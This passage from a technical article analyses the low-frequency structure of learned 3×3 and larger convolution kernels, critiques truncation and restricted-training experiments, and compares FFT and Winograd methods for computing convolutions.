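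In the thesis, a kernel is symmetric if β² is at most 0.25, antisymmetric if it is at least 0.75, and mixed otherwise. By these rules, 3% of random kernels are symmetric, 57% mixed and 40% antisymmetric.

After training, antisymmetric kernels dominated the early layers of both VGG16 and ResNet50, and symmetric kernels dominated the deep ones. The deep-layer result is the more striking departure from chance because few random kernels are symmetric, whereas antisymmetric kernels are already common before training. The pattern differed somewhat between the two networks, which Frija-Altarac tentatively attributes to differences in architecture, such as ResNet50's skip connections, which let signals bypass layers.

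These counts cover only the largest tenth of the kernels in the largest tenth of the filters. In a layer with 512 filters of 512 kernels each, that is about 2,600 kernels, or 1%. In VGG16's first layer, a tenth of the filters is about six, and each has three kernels, so the result for that layer is based on very few kernels. Selecting by size doesn't change the baseline for normally distributed weights, because a random kernel's size is independent of its shape, but in a trained layer the largest kernels may be very different from the rest.

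This selection may help explain why the symmetry changes while the energy distributions, which cover all the kernels, remain similar. Alternatively, energy may move from the gradient components to the constant component with depth, while their total stays about the same.

### Orientation within and between layers

Energy shares also don't show how the kernels within a filter relate to each other, which depends on the kernels' signs. First-layer filters whose red, green and blue kernels all slope the same way detect edges in brightness. Frija-Altarac found some others whose kernels slope in opposite directions and which detect edges between colours, such as yellow and blue. The symmetric filters tended to be coloured and to have few large weights.

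In deeper layers, a filter's kernels tended to slope in either direction along a single axis. Their constant components also tended to cancel, with the signed values usually averaging about zero among the ten largest filters in each layer. Such a filter responds little to a uniform signal shared by all its input channels, even though a table of energy shares would still show a large constant component for its kernels.

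The last layers mostly favoured vertical gradients. Frija-Altarac connects this to "weight banding", which Petrov and colleagues described in 2021. When they trained the network on images rotated by 90°, the bands turned too, so their direction depends on the training images.

Frija-Altarac also measured the angles between filters in neighbouring layers of VGG16, comparing each filter's main axis with the kernels in the next layer that receive its output. All angles were equally common at initialisation, but after training they clustered around 0° and 180°. Rectified gradient filters applied one after another pass the most signal when aligned and the least when at right angles, so Frija-Altarac suggests that the network organises itself to preserve orientation.

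There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. If most gradients in the deep layers are vertical, a kernel will usually align with any filter in the previous layer, whether or not it receives that filter's output. A comparison with random initialisation cannot rule this out. Pairing each kernel with a randomly chosen filter from the previous layer would measure the alignment expected from the shared direction alone. (The angles 0° and 180° also have to count as one result, because the sign of the eigenvector that defines the filter's axis is arbitrary.)

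### Patterns fitted to the kernels

The cosine patterns are fixed in advance, so an analyst may miss a common pattern that doesn't resemble any of them. Principal component analysis derives the patterns from the kernels themselves. It treats each 3×3 kernel as a list of nine numbers and finds the pattern that captures the most energy over the whole collection. It then finds the best pattern orthogonal to the first, and so on until there are nine. (The usual version first subtracts the average kernel and so measures variance instead of energy.)

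Fukuzaki and Ikehara applied this method to VGG16 in 2022. According to Frija-Altarac, the energy was concentrated in the first few fitted components, which closely resembled the constant and gradient patterns of the cosine basis. This resemblance supports using cosines for VGG16.

Symmetry accounts for part of such a resemblance. If every kernel were as common in a network as its rotated and reflected copies, the saddle would be a principal component whatever the kernels were, and so would the difference between the two stripe patterns. The kernels would still determine which components come first, and whether the gradients have equal rows or a heavier middle row like Sobel's. Finding the constant and gradient patterns among the first components is therefore evidence of what the network learned, but a saddle further down may only reflect the symmetry.

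Fitted patterns also have an unfair advantage in comparisons of energy. If the average kernel isn't subtracted, the first three principal components capture at least as much of the energy in the kernels they were fitted to as any three fixed patterns do. Even for 192 random kernels, the first component would hold about 15% of the energy, compared with 11.1% for a fixed pattern. Fitting the patterns to half of the kernels and measuring energy on the other half removes the advantage.

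Averaging the kernels themselves is riskier because opposite gradients cancel. A layer with equal numbers of Sobel kernels and their negatives, plus a few weak blurs, has a perfectly symmetric average even though most of its kernels are antisymmetric. Alsallakh and colleagues (2025) measured the rotational symmetry of average kernels and, according to Frija-Altarac and Toews, found that it rises towards the network's output. Frija-Altarac measures kernels individually and still finds more symmetry in deep layers, so cancellation does not explain the whole trend.

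Nor does symmetry imply low frequency. The Laplacian has β² = 0 and no constant component at all.

Clustering assigns each kernel to one of several typical shapes instead of writing it as a sum. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) clustered more than a million kernels of each size, 5×5 and 7×7, from depthwise convolutions. In these convolutions, each kernel filters a single channel, and a separate 1×1 convolution mixes the channels. The researchers first subtracted each kernel's mean and scaled the result to length one. Subtracting the mean removes the constant component, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 79% and 62%.

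They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent each kernel by a single number between 0 and 1. They then looked at the reconstructions across this range and labelled about ten recurring shapes by eye. Most were a centre that contrasts with its surroundings, a first or second derivative of that shape, or a cross. They counted a 7×7 kernel as clustered if its cosine dissimilarity from at least one reconstruction was below 0.3.

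This rule classified 97% of the kernels in the small version of ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network with 7×7 kernels, and 95% in the small version of the original ConvNeXt. It classified 79% in MogaNet and 57% in ConvMixer. Random 7×7 kernels would almost never meet the threshold, but it is still fairly loose. A dissimilarity of 0.3 is a cosine of 0.7, and 0.7² is 0.49, so a classified kernel can have just over half of its remaining energy outside the matching shape.

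Across the ten models that Babaiee and colleagues list, the correlation between accuracy and the share of kernels that fit the clusters is about 0.5, and it falls to about 0.1 without ConvMixer. This is weak support for their suggestion that more accurate models generally have more such kernels. More consistently, each version of ConvNeXt V2 had a higher clustered share when trained on the larger of two image collections.

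The mix of shapes also changed with depth. In ConvNeXt V2, centre-surround shapes dominated the first layers, while crosses became more common in later layers and made up almost all of the recognised shapes in the last one. In EfficientNet-B4, which has 5×5 kernels, solid squares appeared suddenly in one layer. Retraining the network from two different random starts gave a similar trend.

In random samples of ordinary convolution kernels from VGG and ResNet, by contrast, Babaiee and colleagues saw no recognisable structure. Frija-Altarac and Toews found strong low-frequency energy in the same families. The findings are compatible. Kernels that mix the constant and gradient patterns in every possible proportion have all their energy in three components, but they form a continuous cloud instead of separate clusters, so a random sample would show few repeated shapes.

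The autoencoder also worked poorly on 3×3 kernels. For these, Babaiee and colleagues used k-means, which assigns each kernel to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. With ten clusters, k-means again found centre-surround and first-derivative shapes in MobileNetV3. But nine cosine coefficients already describe a 3×3 kernel concisely, and they have the same meaning in every layer and network.

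Fitted shapes are more useful for large kernels. For example, a round Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of one pixel, at the centre of a 7×7 kernel, has these energy shares:

| Cosine components | Share |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25.6% |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) together | 45.8% |
| (2, 2) | 20.5% |
| All others | 8.1% |

A single fitted shape describes the blob, while the cosine transform needs four sizeable coefficients, which a reader might not recognise as a blob. The same is true of crosses and off-centre squares. A fitted basis is better when many kernels share a shape that the cosine transform spreads across several patterns, and when the analyst can check the basis on kernels left out of the fit. Fixed patterns are better for comparing networks, because a component fitted to one network may have no counterpart in another.

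### Large kernels and patch filters

The clusters found by Babaiee and colleagues are useful evidence about large kernels, but they are not a frequency survey. No measurement of cosine or Fourier energy shares in large-kernel networks appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, either for ConvNeXt's 7×7 kernels or for larger ones. A survey would need to include the constant component and compare the energy share of the three lowest components with the 7×7 baseline of 6.1%. It would also need zero-padded Fourier magnitudes for off-centre shapes, because their cosine shares depend on position.

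The same gap exists for vision transformers, which split an image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and first multiply each patch by learned filters of the same size. Many newer convolutional networks start with a similar layer. Babaiee and colleagues left it out of their analysis because earlier work had found that it learns Gabor-like filters, which are waves that fade away from a centre. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) describes such localised waves as perhaps the most frequently observed features shared by different vision models. Neither work gives energy shares for patch filters.

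Patch filters would suit a cosine survey in one respect, because the patches don't overlap. Each filter is applied at fixed block positions, much as the cosine patterns are in JPEG, so a pattern's position within the patch is part of what the filter measures. But a 16×16 kernel has 256 components, so the three lowest would hold only 1.2% of a random kernel's energy. A fairer comparison with the three lowest components of a 3×3 kernel would use the 28 components with an overall frequency of 1/6 cycle per pixel or less, which would hold 10.9% of a random kernel's energy.

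## Testing whether the frequencies matter to the network

The three lowest cosine components hold 79% of the average kernel's energy in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50. But a component can hold a lot of energy and still have little effect on a network's output. Several groups have therefore removed components and measured the effect on accuracy, the percentage of test images classified correctly. They have used three kinds of experiment, only one of which tests the weights that training produced.

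### Three kinds of test

Truncation without retraining is the most direct test. The researcher sets chosen coefficients of every kernel in a trained network to zero, rebuilds the kernels and measures accuracy. Keeping only the three lowest-frequency components turns the Sobel kernel into three equal rows of (−1.33, 0, 1.33) and the Laplacian into nine zeros. No other weights change, so any loss of accuracy comes from the missing components.

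Another test adds fine-tuning, which means training a network further from its existing weights, usually in small steps. If a truncated network regains its performance, its architecture can do the task with restricted kernels, and training can reach such a solution from the trained weights. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the removed components may have been essential in the original network even if other weights now compensate for their absence.

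Researchers can also train a network from scratch with only a few components per kernel. This tests which components the task requires, but it doesn't show which ones an unrestricted network uses.

Retrained networks can compensate for missing stripe components by combining layers. Applying the slope (1, 0, −1) twice has the same effect as applying the five-weight row (1, 0, −2, 0, 1), which detects lines. A ReLU between the two layers need not prevent this, because one channel can carry a signal and another its negative, and the next layer can subtract one from the other to recover the original. A network without stripe components can therefore learn to detect lines in two steps, but only if it is retrained after they are removed.

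### Truncating trained networks

Frija-Altarac and Toews truncated VGG16 and ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, keeping between one and nine of the lowest components in every 3×3 kernel. Accuracy dropped sharply before any fine-tuning. This drop is compatible with the 79% energy share, because a kernel that keeps 79% of its energy still loses a part whose length is √0.21, or 46%, of the kernel's length. These errors can also build up across VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers.

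They then fine-tuned the remaining coefficients for eight epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. With three components, the networks recovered to between 92% and 94% of their original accuracy, and most of the improvement came in the first epoch. The paper gives 94% for ResNet50 and 92% for VGG16, while Frija-Altarac's thesis has the two figures reversed. This doesn't affect the general result, but it leaves unclear which figure belongs to which network.

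The thesis concludes from the recovery that most of the information in learned filters lies in the low frequencies. The sharp drop before fine-tuning is evidence against this, because the original networks could not work properly without the other six components. Fine-tuning also lasted eight epochs on ImageNet, or about 40,000 updates of 256 images each, which may have given the networks time to adapt. The recovery supports a narrower claim, that fine-tuning the trained network can produce a three-component network of similar accuracy.

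Ulicny and colleagues, whose harmonic networks build kernels from cosine patterns, had already truncated trained networks more selectively. They started with a wide residual network, a 28-layer classifier with many channels per layer, and trained it in the ordinary way on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes. They rewrote its 3×3 kernels as cosine coefficients, left the first layer intact and truncated the rest without retraining. The journal version by Ulicny and colleagues defines three ways to choose the coefficients:

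- Uniform selection keeps the same components in every layer.
- Progressive selection keeps fewer components in deeper layers.
- Adaptive selection removes a component from a layer if its coefficients there have a small enough share of the layer's total, measured by absolute size.

Uniform selection did worst. The other two reduced the network's size by more than 20% without losing accuracy, and the best progressive scheme lost less than 1% while reducing it by 45%. High frequencies evidently mattered more in the early layers than in the deep ones. This is direct evidence about learned weights, and it suggests that applying a single rule to every layer, as in the VGG16 and ResNet50 experiment, removes components where they matter most.

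On ImageNet, Ulicny and colleagues converted a ResNet50 without its usual pooling step. With all nine components, the conversion reproduced the original accuracy exactly. They then kept all nine in the early layers, six in the layers that work on 14×14 arrays and three in the last layers. This removed 23% of the network's parameters (its trained numbers) and lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. Five epochs of fine-tuning brought accuracy back to within about a quarter of a point of the original.

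Ulicny and colleagues also fine-tuned two untruncated versions for the same five epochs, which gives a fairer comparison. The ordinary version had an error rate of 24.34%, the version with all nine cosine components had 24.06%, and the truncated version had 24.62%. Truncation therefore raised the error rate by 0.28 to 0.56 points. This is far less than the loss in the experiment by Frija-Altarac and Toews, where 6 to 8% of baseline accuracy was still missing. But Ulicny and colleagues also used a learning rate one hundred times higher, so the milder truncation may not explain the whole difference.

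### Training with a few components

Frija-Altarac and Toews also trained VGG16 and ResNet20, a small residual network, from scratch on CIFAR-100. Each kernel was a sum of the permitted cosine patterns, and training adjusted only their coefficients. These are the accuracies:

| Components in each kernel | VGG16 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: constant | 32.5% | 43.0% |
| 3: also both gradients | 66.6% | 62.8% |
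| 4: also (1, 1) | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| 6: also (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| 8: also (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| 9: all | 73.0% | 68.1% |

With three components, VGG16 reached 91% of its baseline accuracy and ResNet20 reached 92%. With six, both reached 98%. The last component, (2, 2), made no clear difference to either network. All the runs used the settings that worked best with nine components, so the restricted networks might have done somewhat better with settings chosen for fewer components.

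With only the constant component, every 3×3 kernel is a uniform blur multiplied by one number. ResNet20 still classifies 43% of the pictures correctly, ten percentage points more than VGG16. Its skip connections probably help, because they carry an unblurred copy of the signal past each pair of layers, and the difference between a signal and its blurred copy contains the fine detail. In VGG16, every path passes through the same number of blurs.

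The thesis also reports the reverse test, which removes low-frequency components from VGG16 before training:

| Components removed | Components left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 73.0% |
| Constant | 8 | 65.7% |
| Constant and both gradients | 6 | 53.5% |
| Also (1, 1) | 5 | 48.4% |
| Also (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 3 | 30.6% |
| All but (2, 2) | 1 | 2.7% |

VGG16 reached 73% of its baseline accuracy without the three lowest components and 91% with only those three. These figures add up to 164%, so they can't be shares of a total.

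The thesis nevertheless describes the low-frequency components as "accounting for over 92% of classification performance". Unlike energy, accuracy does not divide into shares that add up to 100%, because one set of components can substitute for another, and both then get credit for the same correct answers.

The two tables show how far the credit depends on order. This is the gain in VGG16's accuracy from each group of components, in percentage points, when the groups enter from the lowest frequency up and from the highest down:

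| Components | Gain from the lowest up | Gain from the highest down |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 32.5 | 7.3 |
| Both gradients | 34.2 | 12.2 |
| (1, 1) | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 3.4 | 17.8 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 1.3 | 27.9 |
| (2, 2) | 0.1 | 2.7 |

Each column adds up to the full 73.0%, apart from rounding. The frequencies (1, 2) and (2, 1) seem to contribute almost nothing going up, but they contribute more than any other group going down, because the network has little else to use when they are added.

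The high-frequency components can do so much partly because they differ less from the low-frequency ones than their names imply. The stripe row (1, −2, 1) has three times the energy of the edge row (−1, 0, 1), but both respond equally strongly to a wave of 1/4 cycle per pixel. ReLU can also create low frequencies that the kernels lack.

The experiments favour low frequencies when the number of components is equal. The three lowest components gave 66.6% accuracy and the three highest gave 30.6%. The constant alone gave 32.5%, while (2, 2) alone gave 2.7%, not far above the 1% expected from guessing. But the three highest components are an extreme choice, and these results cover only two of the 84 ways to choose three components out of nine.

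### Low frequencies or fewer weights?

A network with three components per kernel has a third as many trained parameters in its 3×3 layers as the full network. It may do well because low frequencies are useful, or because the full network had more weights than it needed. Two sets of earlier experiments help separate these explanations.

In DCT-Conv, Chęciński and Wawrzyński built kernels from trained cosine coefficients and switched off a random subset of the coefficients, with low and high frequencies equally likely to be switched off. They trained each network from scratch on CIFAR-100 and averaged five runs for each result.

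| VGG-16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 71.8% |
| All cosine coefficients | 72.2% |
| 30% switched off | 70.9% |
| 50% switched off | 71.0% |
| 70% switched off | 69.3% |
| 90% switched off | 65.2% |

The network kept 97% of its ordinary accuracy with a random 30% of its coefficients, while the VGG16 of Frija-Altarac and Toews kept only 91% with the lowest third. A random tenth was also enough for 91%, although it left about 39% of the kernels with no coefficients.

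This comparison is rough because the two groups used different versions of VGG16 and different training settings. More importantly, Chęciński and Wawrzyński drew a separate selection for each kernel, so every layer still had all nine patterns available somewhere, while Frija-Altarac and Toews gave every kernel the same three. The comparison still shows that keeping 91% of baseline accuracy with a third of the coefficients is weak evidence that low frequencies play a special role, though it does not show that random frequencies are better than low ones.

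ResNet50 gives an even more striking result. When Chęciński and Wawrzyński replaced only its 3×3 layers, its accuracy changed as follows:

| ResNet50, 3×3 coefficients switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 67.0% |
| None | 68.3% |
| 99% | 73.3% |
| 99.9% | 71.4% |
| 99.99% | 64.2% |
| All | 34.2% |

With 99% of its 3×3 coefficients removed, the network scored more than six points higher than with ordinary convolution. It still beat the original with 99.9% removed, which left about 11,300 of 11.3 million. The network probably had far too many weights for 50,000 small training pictures, so removing most of them would have reduced overfitting. It kept its 1×1 kernels and skip connections, which would explain why it could still classify a third of the pictures correctly with every 3×3 coefficient switched off. In a network like this, accuracy after restricted training is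 very weak evidence of which components an ordinary network uses.

Chęciński and Wawrzyński write that networks still beat the originals with up to about half of their coefficients switched off, but their VGG-16 fell slightly below the original with only 30% switched off.

Harmonic networks, which keep the lowest frequencies, offer a different control. Ulicny and colleagues compared wide residual networks restricted in this way with ordinary ones that had fewer channels and a similar number of parameters. The first layer kept all its frequencies. The figures are median error rates from five runs:

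| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full width | 36.5 million | 3.91% | 18.75% |
| Harmonic, nine components | 36.5 million | 3.86% | 18.57% |
| Harmonic, six components | 24.4 million | 3.84% | 18.58% |
| Ordinary, narrower | 23.4 million | 4.01% | 19.38% |
| Harmonic, three components | 12.3 million | 4.25% | 19.97% |
| Ordinary, narrowest | 13.1 million | 4.09% | 20.17% |

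Dropping the three highest components did not measurably reduce performance, and the six-component harmonic network outperformed the narrower ordinary network on both datasets. The three-component network had no consistent advantage over the narrowest ordinary network, doing slightly better on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Ulicny and colleagues conclude that some of the missing coefficients carry important information.

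On CIFAR-100, the three-component network kept a little over 98% of the full ordinary network's accuracy. So did the narrowest ordinary network, which has all nine components. Any sensible way of shrinking a large network can therefore keep a high percentage of its accuracy.

A small drop in accuracy can also be a large relative increase in errors. On small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five classes, a compact harmonic network with 131,000 parameters had an error rate of 1.17%. With six components per 3×3 kernel, the network had fewer than 88,000 parameters and an error rate of 1.34%. With three, it had fewer than 45,000 parameters and an error rate of 1.64%. This smallest version kept 99.5% of the 131,000-parameter network's accuracy but made 40% more errors.

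The deeper layers of the wide residual network put more weight on low frequencies even when all nine components were available. The constant pattern had 54% of the total weight in the last layer, compared with 12% in the first. This is why Ulicny and colleagues truncate deep layers more heavily. A ResNet50 they trained this way from scratch on ImageNet had 19.7 million parameters instead of 25.6 million. Its error rate was 23.21%, compared with 23.83% for the ordinary network and 22.98% for the harmonic network with all nine components.

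### Gains from the basis itself

Networks that train all nine cosine coefficients often do slightly better than ordinary ones, although both can form the same kernels. In a smaller wide residual network, Ulicny and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-100 error from 24.07% to 23.22% by using cosine patterns in the residual blocks. The standard deviation between runs was about a quarter of a percentage point, so this gain is probably real.

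The choice of frequencies can't explain such a gain. Gradient descent changes each trained number in proportion to the slope of the error, and in an orthonormal basis these changes add up to exactly the same change in the kernel as ordinary training makes. The same holds with momentum and with the usual penalty on large weights. If the initial weights are normally distributed with equal variance, they also have the same distribution in either basis. A real gain must come from some other difference, such as how the coefficients are scaled or initialised.

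The unscaled formula printed for DCT-Conv would create such a difference. Because its patterns have unequal lengths, the constant component changes four times as fast as the (2, 2) component at the same learning rate. If Chęciński and Wawrzyński's code follows the printed formula, even their randomly initialised kernels are weighted toward low frequencies.

An analyst who trains cosine coefficients should therefore use scaled patterns and confirm that the nine-component network performs like an ordinary one. Otherwise, differences in performance could reflect how fast the components train as well as which ones were removed.

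### A sounder protocol

To test whether a trained network depends on its low frequencies:

1. Rewrite every 3×3 kernel in the orthonormal cosine basis with all nine components. Check that accuracy does not change.
2. Keep only the three lowest components in every layer and measure accuracy without retraining. Then remove those three and keep the other six.
3. If the network uses batch normalisation, recompute its statistics and measure again.
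4. Repeat the truncation with random subspaces, as described below.
5. Truncate one layer at a time and leave the rest of the network intact.
6. Measure specific behaviours as well as accuracy.
7. If fine-tuning follows, give every control the same fine-tuning.

Step 3 matters because batch normalisation rescales each channel using an average and a spread recorded during training. Truncating the kernels changes the channel's actual average and spread, so the recorded values no longer match and the network may fail only because its signals have the wrong scale. Recomputing both statistics on training images corrects this without changing any kernel. If accuracy returns, the truncated kernels still contain most of the information the network needs.

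The random subspace in step 4 is spanned by three patterns chosen without favoring any frequency. A QR decomposition of a 9×3 matrix of normally distributed random numbers gives these patterns as the orthonormal columns of a matrix Q. If a kernel's nine weights form a column k, the truncated kernel is QQᵀk. Every kernel in a layer should use the same Q, just as every kernel uses the same cosine patterns. Repeating the test with twenty or more random matrices shows how much the result varies.

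A random subspace of three patterns keeps only 3/9 of the energy on average, whereas the three lowest components keep 79% in VGG16, so the low frequencies will probably do better in this comparison. A second control should match the energy. A random subspace of seven patterns keeps 7/9, or 78%, on average, which is close to what the three lowest components keep in VGG16. For ResNet50, where the three lowest keep 62%, the closest match is a mixture of runs with five and six patterns.

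If the three lowest components preserve much more accuracy than a random subspace of equal energy, the network depends on them more than their energy would explain. Similar accuracies would mean that the damage depends on the amount of energy removed, regardless of its frequency. The analyst can also test all 84 choices of three cosine components, since each needs only one pass through the test images.

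For retrained networks, random subspaces of three patterns are the more important control, because they leave the same number of trained coefficients as the three lowest components. This comparison does not appear in the work of Frija-Altarac and Toews, Chęciński and Wawrzyński, or Ulicny and colleagues. Narrower networks, like those Ulicny and colleagues trained, are a useful addition.

Truncating one layer at a time shows which layers the effect comes from. VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers, so this takes thirteen measurements for each set of components. The separate losses may not add up to the loss from truncating all layers at once, because a later layer may correct a small error but fail when errors arrive from every earlier layer. It also helps to record how much each layer's output changes on real images, because removing a high-frequency component makes little difference if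 the layer's input contains almost nothing at the frequencies that component responds to.

### Effects on specific behaviours

A single accuracy figure may not show what a frequency component does. Ulicny and colleagues trained networks on images of toys under some lighting conditions and tested them under others. They removed the constant component from the harmonic network's first layer, which keeps that layer's output the same when every pixel brightens by the same amount. The harmonic network's error rate under unfamiliar lighting was 10% to 19%, compared with 26% to 31% for ordinary networks.

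The comparison changes two things at once, because the ordinary networks also have a different design. But the harmonic network did poorly on this test when it kept the constant component, which links the improvement to removing it. In a stricter comparison, limited to networks with similar error rates under familiar lighting, the harmonic ones had a smaller advantage of 1.4 to 4.2 points under unfamiliar lighting. When the training pictures came from all lighting conditions, however, the constant component was still important for good accuracy.

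The effect of switching off coefficients also differs between tasks. Chęciński and Wawrzyński trained two autoencoders to reproduce their input pictures. With 90% of the coefficients switched off, the mean squared error was 2.1 times that of the ordinary network in one and 2.5 times in the other, while VGG-16 lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. Reproducing a picture requires detail that a classifier can ignore. The autoencoders were also much smaller, one with only 5,472 parameters in its convolutional layers, so they had less spare capacity.

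Two networks with similar accuracy can behave differently, even on ordinary test images. The full VGG16 classified 73.0% of CIFAR-100 correctly and the three-component version 66.6%, but with those scores they could both be right on only 40% of the pictures. An analyst can check this by recording how often the two networks give the same answer, including the same wrong answer, and which classes lose the most accuracy.

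## Using Fourier representations for speed

Fourier coefficients can speed up a convolutional network in two unrelated ways. Multiplying coefficients can take less arithmetic than sliding a kernel, and training coefficients in place of weights can take fewer steps. Neither method requires reading the coefficients. When a layer's filters are as large as its input, the coefficients show very little of a filter's shape.

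### Cheaper arithmetic

Sliding a 3×3 kernel over one 64×64 channel takes 9 multiplications per pixel, and a 31×31 kernel takes 961. A layer that uses the FFT gets the same output in three steps:

1. Pad every input channel and every kernel with zeros to a common size, and take the Fourier transform of each.
2. At each frequency, multiply the input's coefficient by the kernel's coefficient, and add up the products over the input channels.
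3. Take one inverse transform for each output channel and crop the result.

Step 2 relies on the convolution theorem. The coefficients of real arrays come in conjugate pairs, so only 64 × 33 = 2,112 of the 4,096 products are needed. Each complex product takes four real multiplications, so the total is 8,448, or about 2.1 per pixel. This count doesn't depend on the size of the kernel. Step 3 is needed at every layer because ReLU works on pixel values.

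The transforms also require arithmetic, but each one is reused in many convolutions. *Fast Training of Convolutional Networks through FFTs* (Mathieu, Henaff and LeCun, 2013) gives the example of a layer with 96 input channels and 256 output channels that processes 128 images at a time. The layer has to convolve a channel with a kernel 3.1 million times, but it needs only about 70,000 transforms, because each transformed channel is used with 256 kernels and each transformed kernel is used with 128 images. This reuse keeps the extra arithmetic to about 18% of the multiplications, based on the operation counts for 64×64 transforms in *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lavin and Gray, 2015).

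With one image and one kernel, no transform can be reused, and the same calculation gives about 57 operations per pixel. That is far more than the 9 that direct convolution needs for a 3×3 kernel, but far fewer than the 961 it needs for a 31×31 kernel. In the 1990s, researchers used FFTs to speed up the first layer of networks that were already trained. Mathieu and colleagues suggest that nobody used them for training because networks then had too few channels for the savings to outweigh the extra computation of the transforms.

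Padding takes back part of the saving. Without it, the Fourier product treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours. A 64×64 channel needs at least one extra row and column of zeros for a 3×3 kernel and 15 for a 31×31 kernel, if the output is to keep its size. The FFT routine that Mathieu and colleagues wrote accepted only powers of two, so even a width of 65 would have become 128. Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft*, searched instead among widths whose only prime factors are 2, 3, 5 and 7, for which Nvidia's FFT library has efficient routines. The multiplications per original pixel, leaving out the transforms, are:

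| Kernel | Sliding | Fourier, no padding | Padded to a power of two | Padded to a width with small factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 9 | 2.1 | 8.1 (128×128) | 2.5 (70×70) |
| 31×31 | 961 | 2.1 | 8.1 (128×128) | 3.2 (80×80) |

An unlucky width can therefore wipe out almost the whole saving for a 3×3 kernel, while a 31×31 kernel hardly notices the difference.

### Why small kernels usually take another route

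Measured times follow the same pattern. Mathieu and colleagues compared their method with two direct implementations on one graphics processor (GPU), using batches of 128 images. These are the times for one training step, in milliseconds:

| Layer | FFT | Direct, Torch7 | Direct, CudaConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 kernels, 32×32 input, 96 to 256 channels | 159 | 660 | 885 |
| 5×5 kernels, 16×16 input, 384 to 384 channels | 213 | 401 | 587 |
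| 3×3 kernels, 16×16 input, 384 to 384 channels | 212 | 215 | 341 |

The FFT times for the last two layers are nearly the same because padding makes all kernels the same size. The direct methods take less time as the kernel shrinks, and at 3×3 the faster one is about as fast as the FFT.

Each of these times covers three passes, and for 3×3 kernels the FFT was not faster in all of them. It took 116 ms to pass the error back to the layer's input, against Torch7's 62 ms. It saved about as much time computing the changes to the weights, which took 47 ms against 96 ms. This pass convolves the input with an array nearly as large as the input, so it amounts to a large-kernel convolution even when the network's kernels are small.

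Vasilache, Mathieu, LeCun and colleagues then compared FFT convolution with cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, on 8,232 combinations of batch, channel, kernel and image size. For 3×3 kernels the FFT was generally slower, though at best it ran at 1.84 times cuDNN's speed. The best case was 5.33 times for 5×5 kernels and 23.54 times for 13×13. For small kernels, the time spent padding, starting several GPU programs and moving data in and out of memory often exceeded the time saved on multiplications.

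Lavin and Gray found a better way to save multiplications with small kernels. They adapted an algorithm by Shmuel Winograd, which computes two neighbouring outputs of a three-weight kernel with four multiplications instead of six. For the inputs d0 to d3 and the weights g0 to g2, the four products are

m1 = (d0 − d2) · g0

m2 = (d1 + d2) · (g0 + g1 + g2)/2

m3 = (d2 − d1) · (g0 − g1 + g2)/2

m4 = (d1 − d3) · g2

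and the two outputs are m1 + m2 + m3 and m2 − m3 − m4.

For the kernel (5, 2, −1) and the inputs (1, 2, 4, 8), the products are −15, 18, 2 and 6, and the outputs are 5 and 10. Sliding the kernel over the inputs gives the same outputs. The factors on the right depend only on the kernel, so the computer works them out once and reuses them at every position.

In two dimensions, Winograd's method cuts the image into small overlapping tiles. A 4×4 tile yields four outputs of a 3×3 kernel with 16 multiplications instead of 36. A 6×6 tile yields 16 outputs with 36 multiplications instead of 144, or 2.25 per output. An FFT applied to tiles needs a 64×64 tile to get down to 2.20 multiplications per output, or a 16×16 tile if it multiplies complex numbers using three real multiplications instead of four. Winograd's method has the advantage because it uses only real numbers.

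Apart from the division by two, two of the four kernel factors are values of the kernel's frequency response. The sum g0 + g1 + g2 is the response at zero, and g0 − g1 + g2 is the response at 1/2 cycle per pixel, up to sign. The other two factors are the first and last weights. Because a kernel stored in Winograd's form mixes frequency responses with raw weights, an analyst who finds one should convert it back before reading it.

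Winograd tiles can't grow much beyond 6×6 because larger tiles need more additions in the transforms and produce larger rounding errors. In *FFT Convolutions are Faster than Winograd on Modern CPUs, Here's Why*, Zlateski, Jia and colleagues (2018) measured an average error of 0.000007 with 6×6 tiles and 0.0012 with 8×8 tiles. The FFT's error stayed below 0.0000003 at every tile size.

Larger tiles waste less work on overlaps. With a 3×3 kernel, a 6×6 tile yields outputs for 44% of its positions and a 27×27 tile for 86%. Zlateski and colleagues wrote equally careful code for the FFT and Winograd's method on ordinary processors, then timed both on twelve layers of two image classifiers, VGG and AlexNet. On the processor for which they give detailed results, the FFT was faster on six layers, Winograd's method was faster on three, and the two were roughly even on three. All of AlexNet's convolutions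 together took 32 ms with the FFT and 59 ms with Winograd's method. They attribute part of the FFT's advantage to its doing more arithmetic per byte fetched, because processors' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their speed at fetching data.

So the number of multiplications alone does not determine which method is faster, even for 3×3 kernels. On GPUs, *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Sparse Convolution* (2026) still describes Winograd's method as the preferred choice in cuDNN for small dense kernels, and says the FFT has significant overhead at 3×3 and 5×5.

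The FFT is also less efficient for strided layers. A layer with a stride of two keeps a quarter of the possible outputs. A direct method computes only those, while the plain Fourier product computes all of them and discards three quarters. Vasilache and colleagues used cuDNN for AlexNet's first layer for this reason.

### Long filters on current hardware

Neural networks use FFT convolution mainly when their filters are very long. Hyena, a model for text and DNA, uses filters as long as its input sequence. Sliding such a filter along a sequence of N elements takes on the order of N² operations, which is impractical for a million elements, while FFT convolution takes on the order of N log N.

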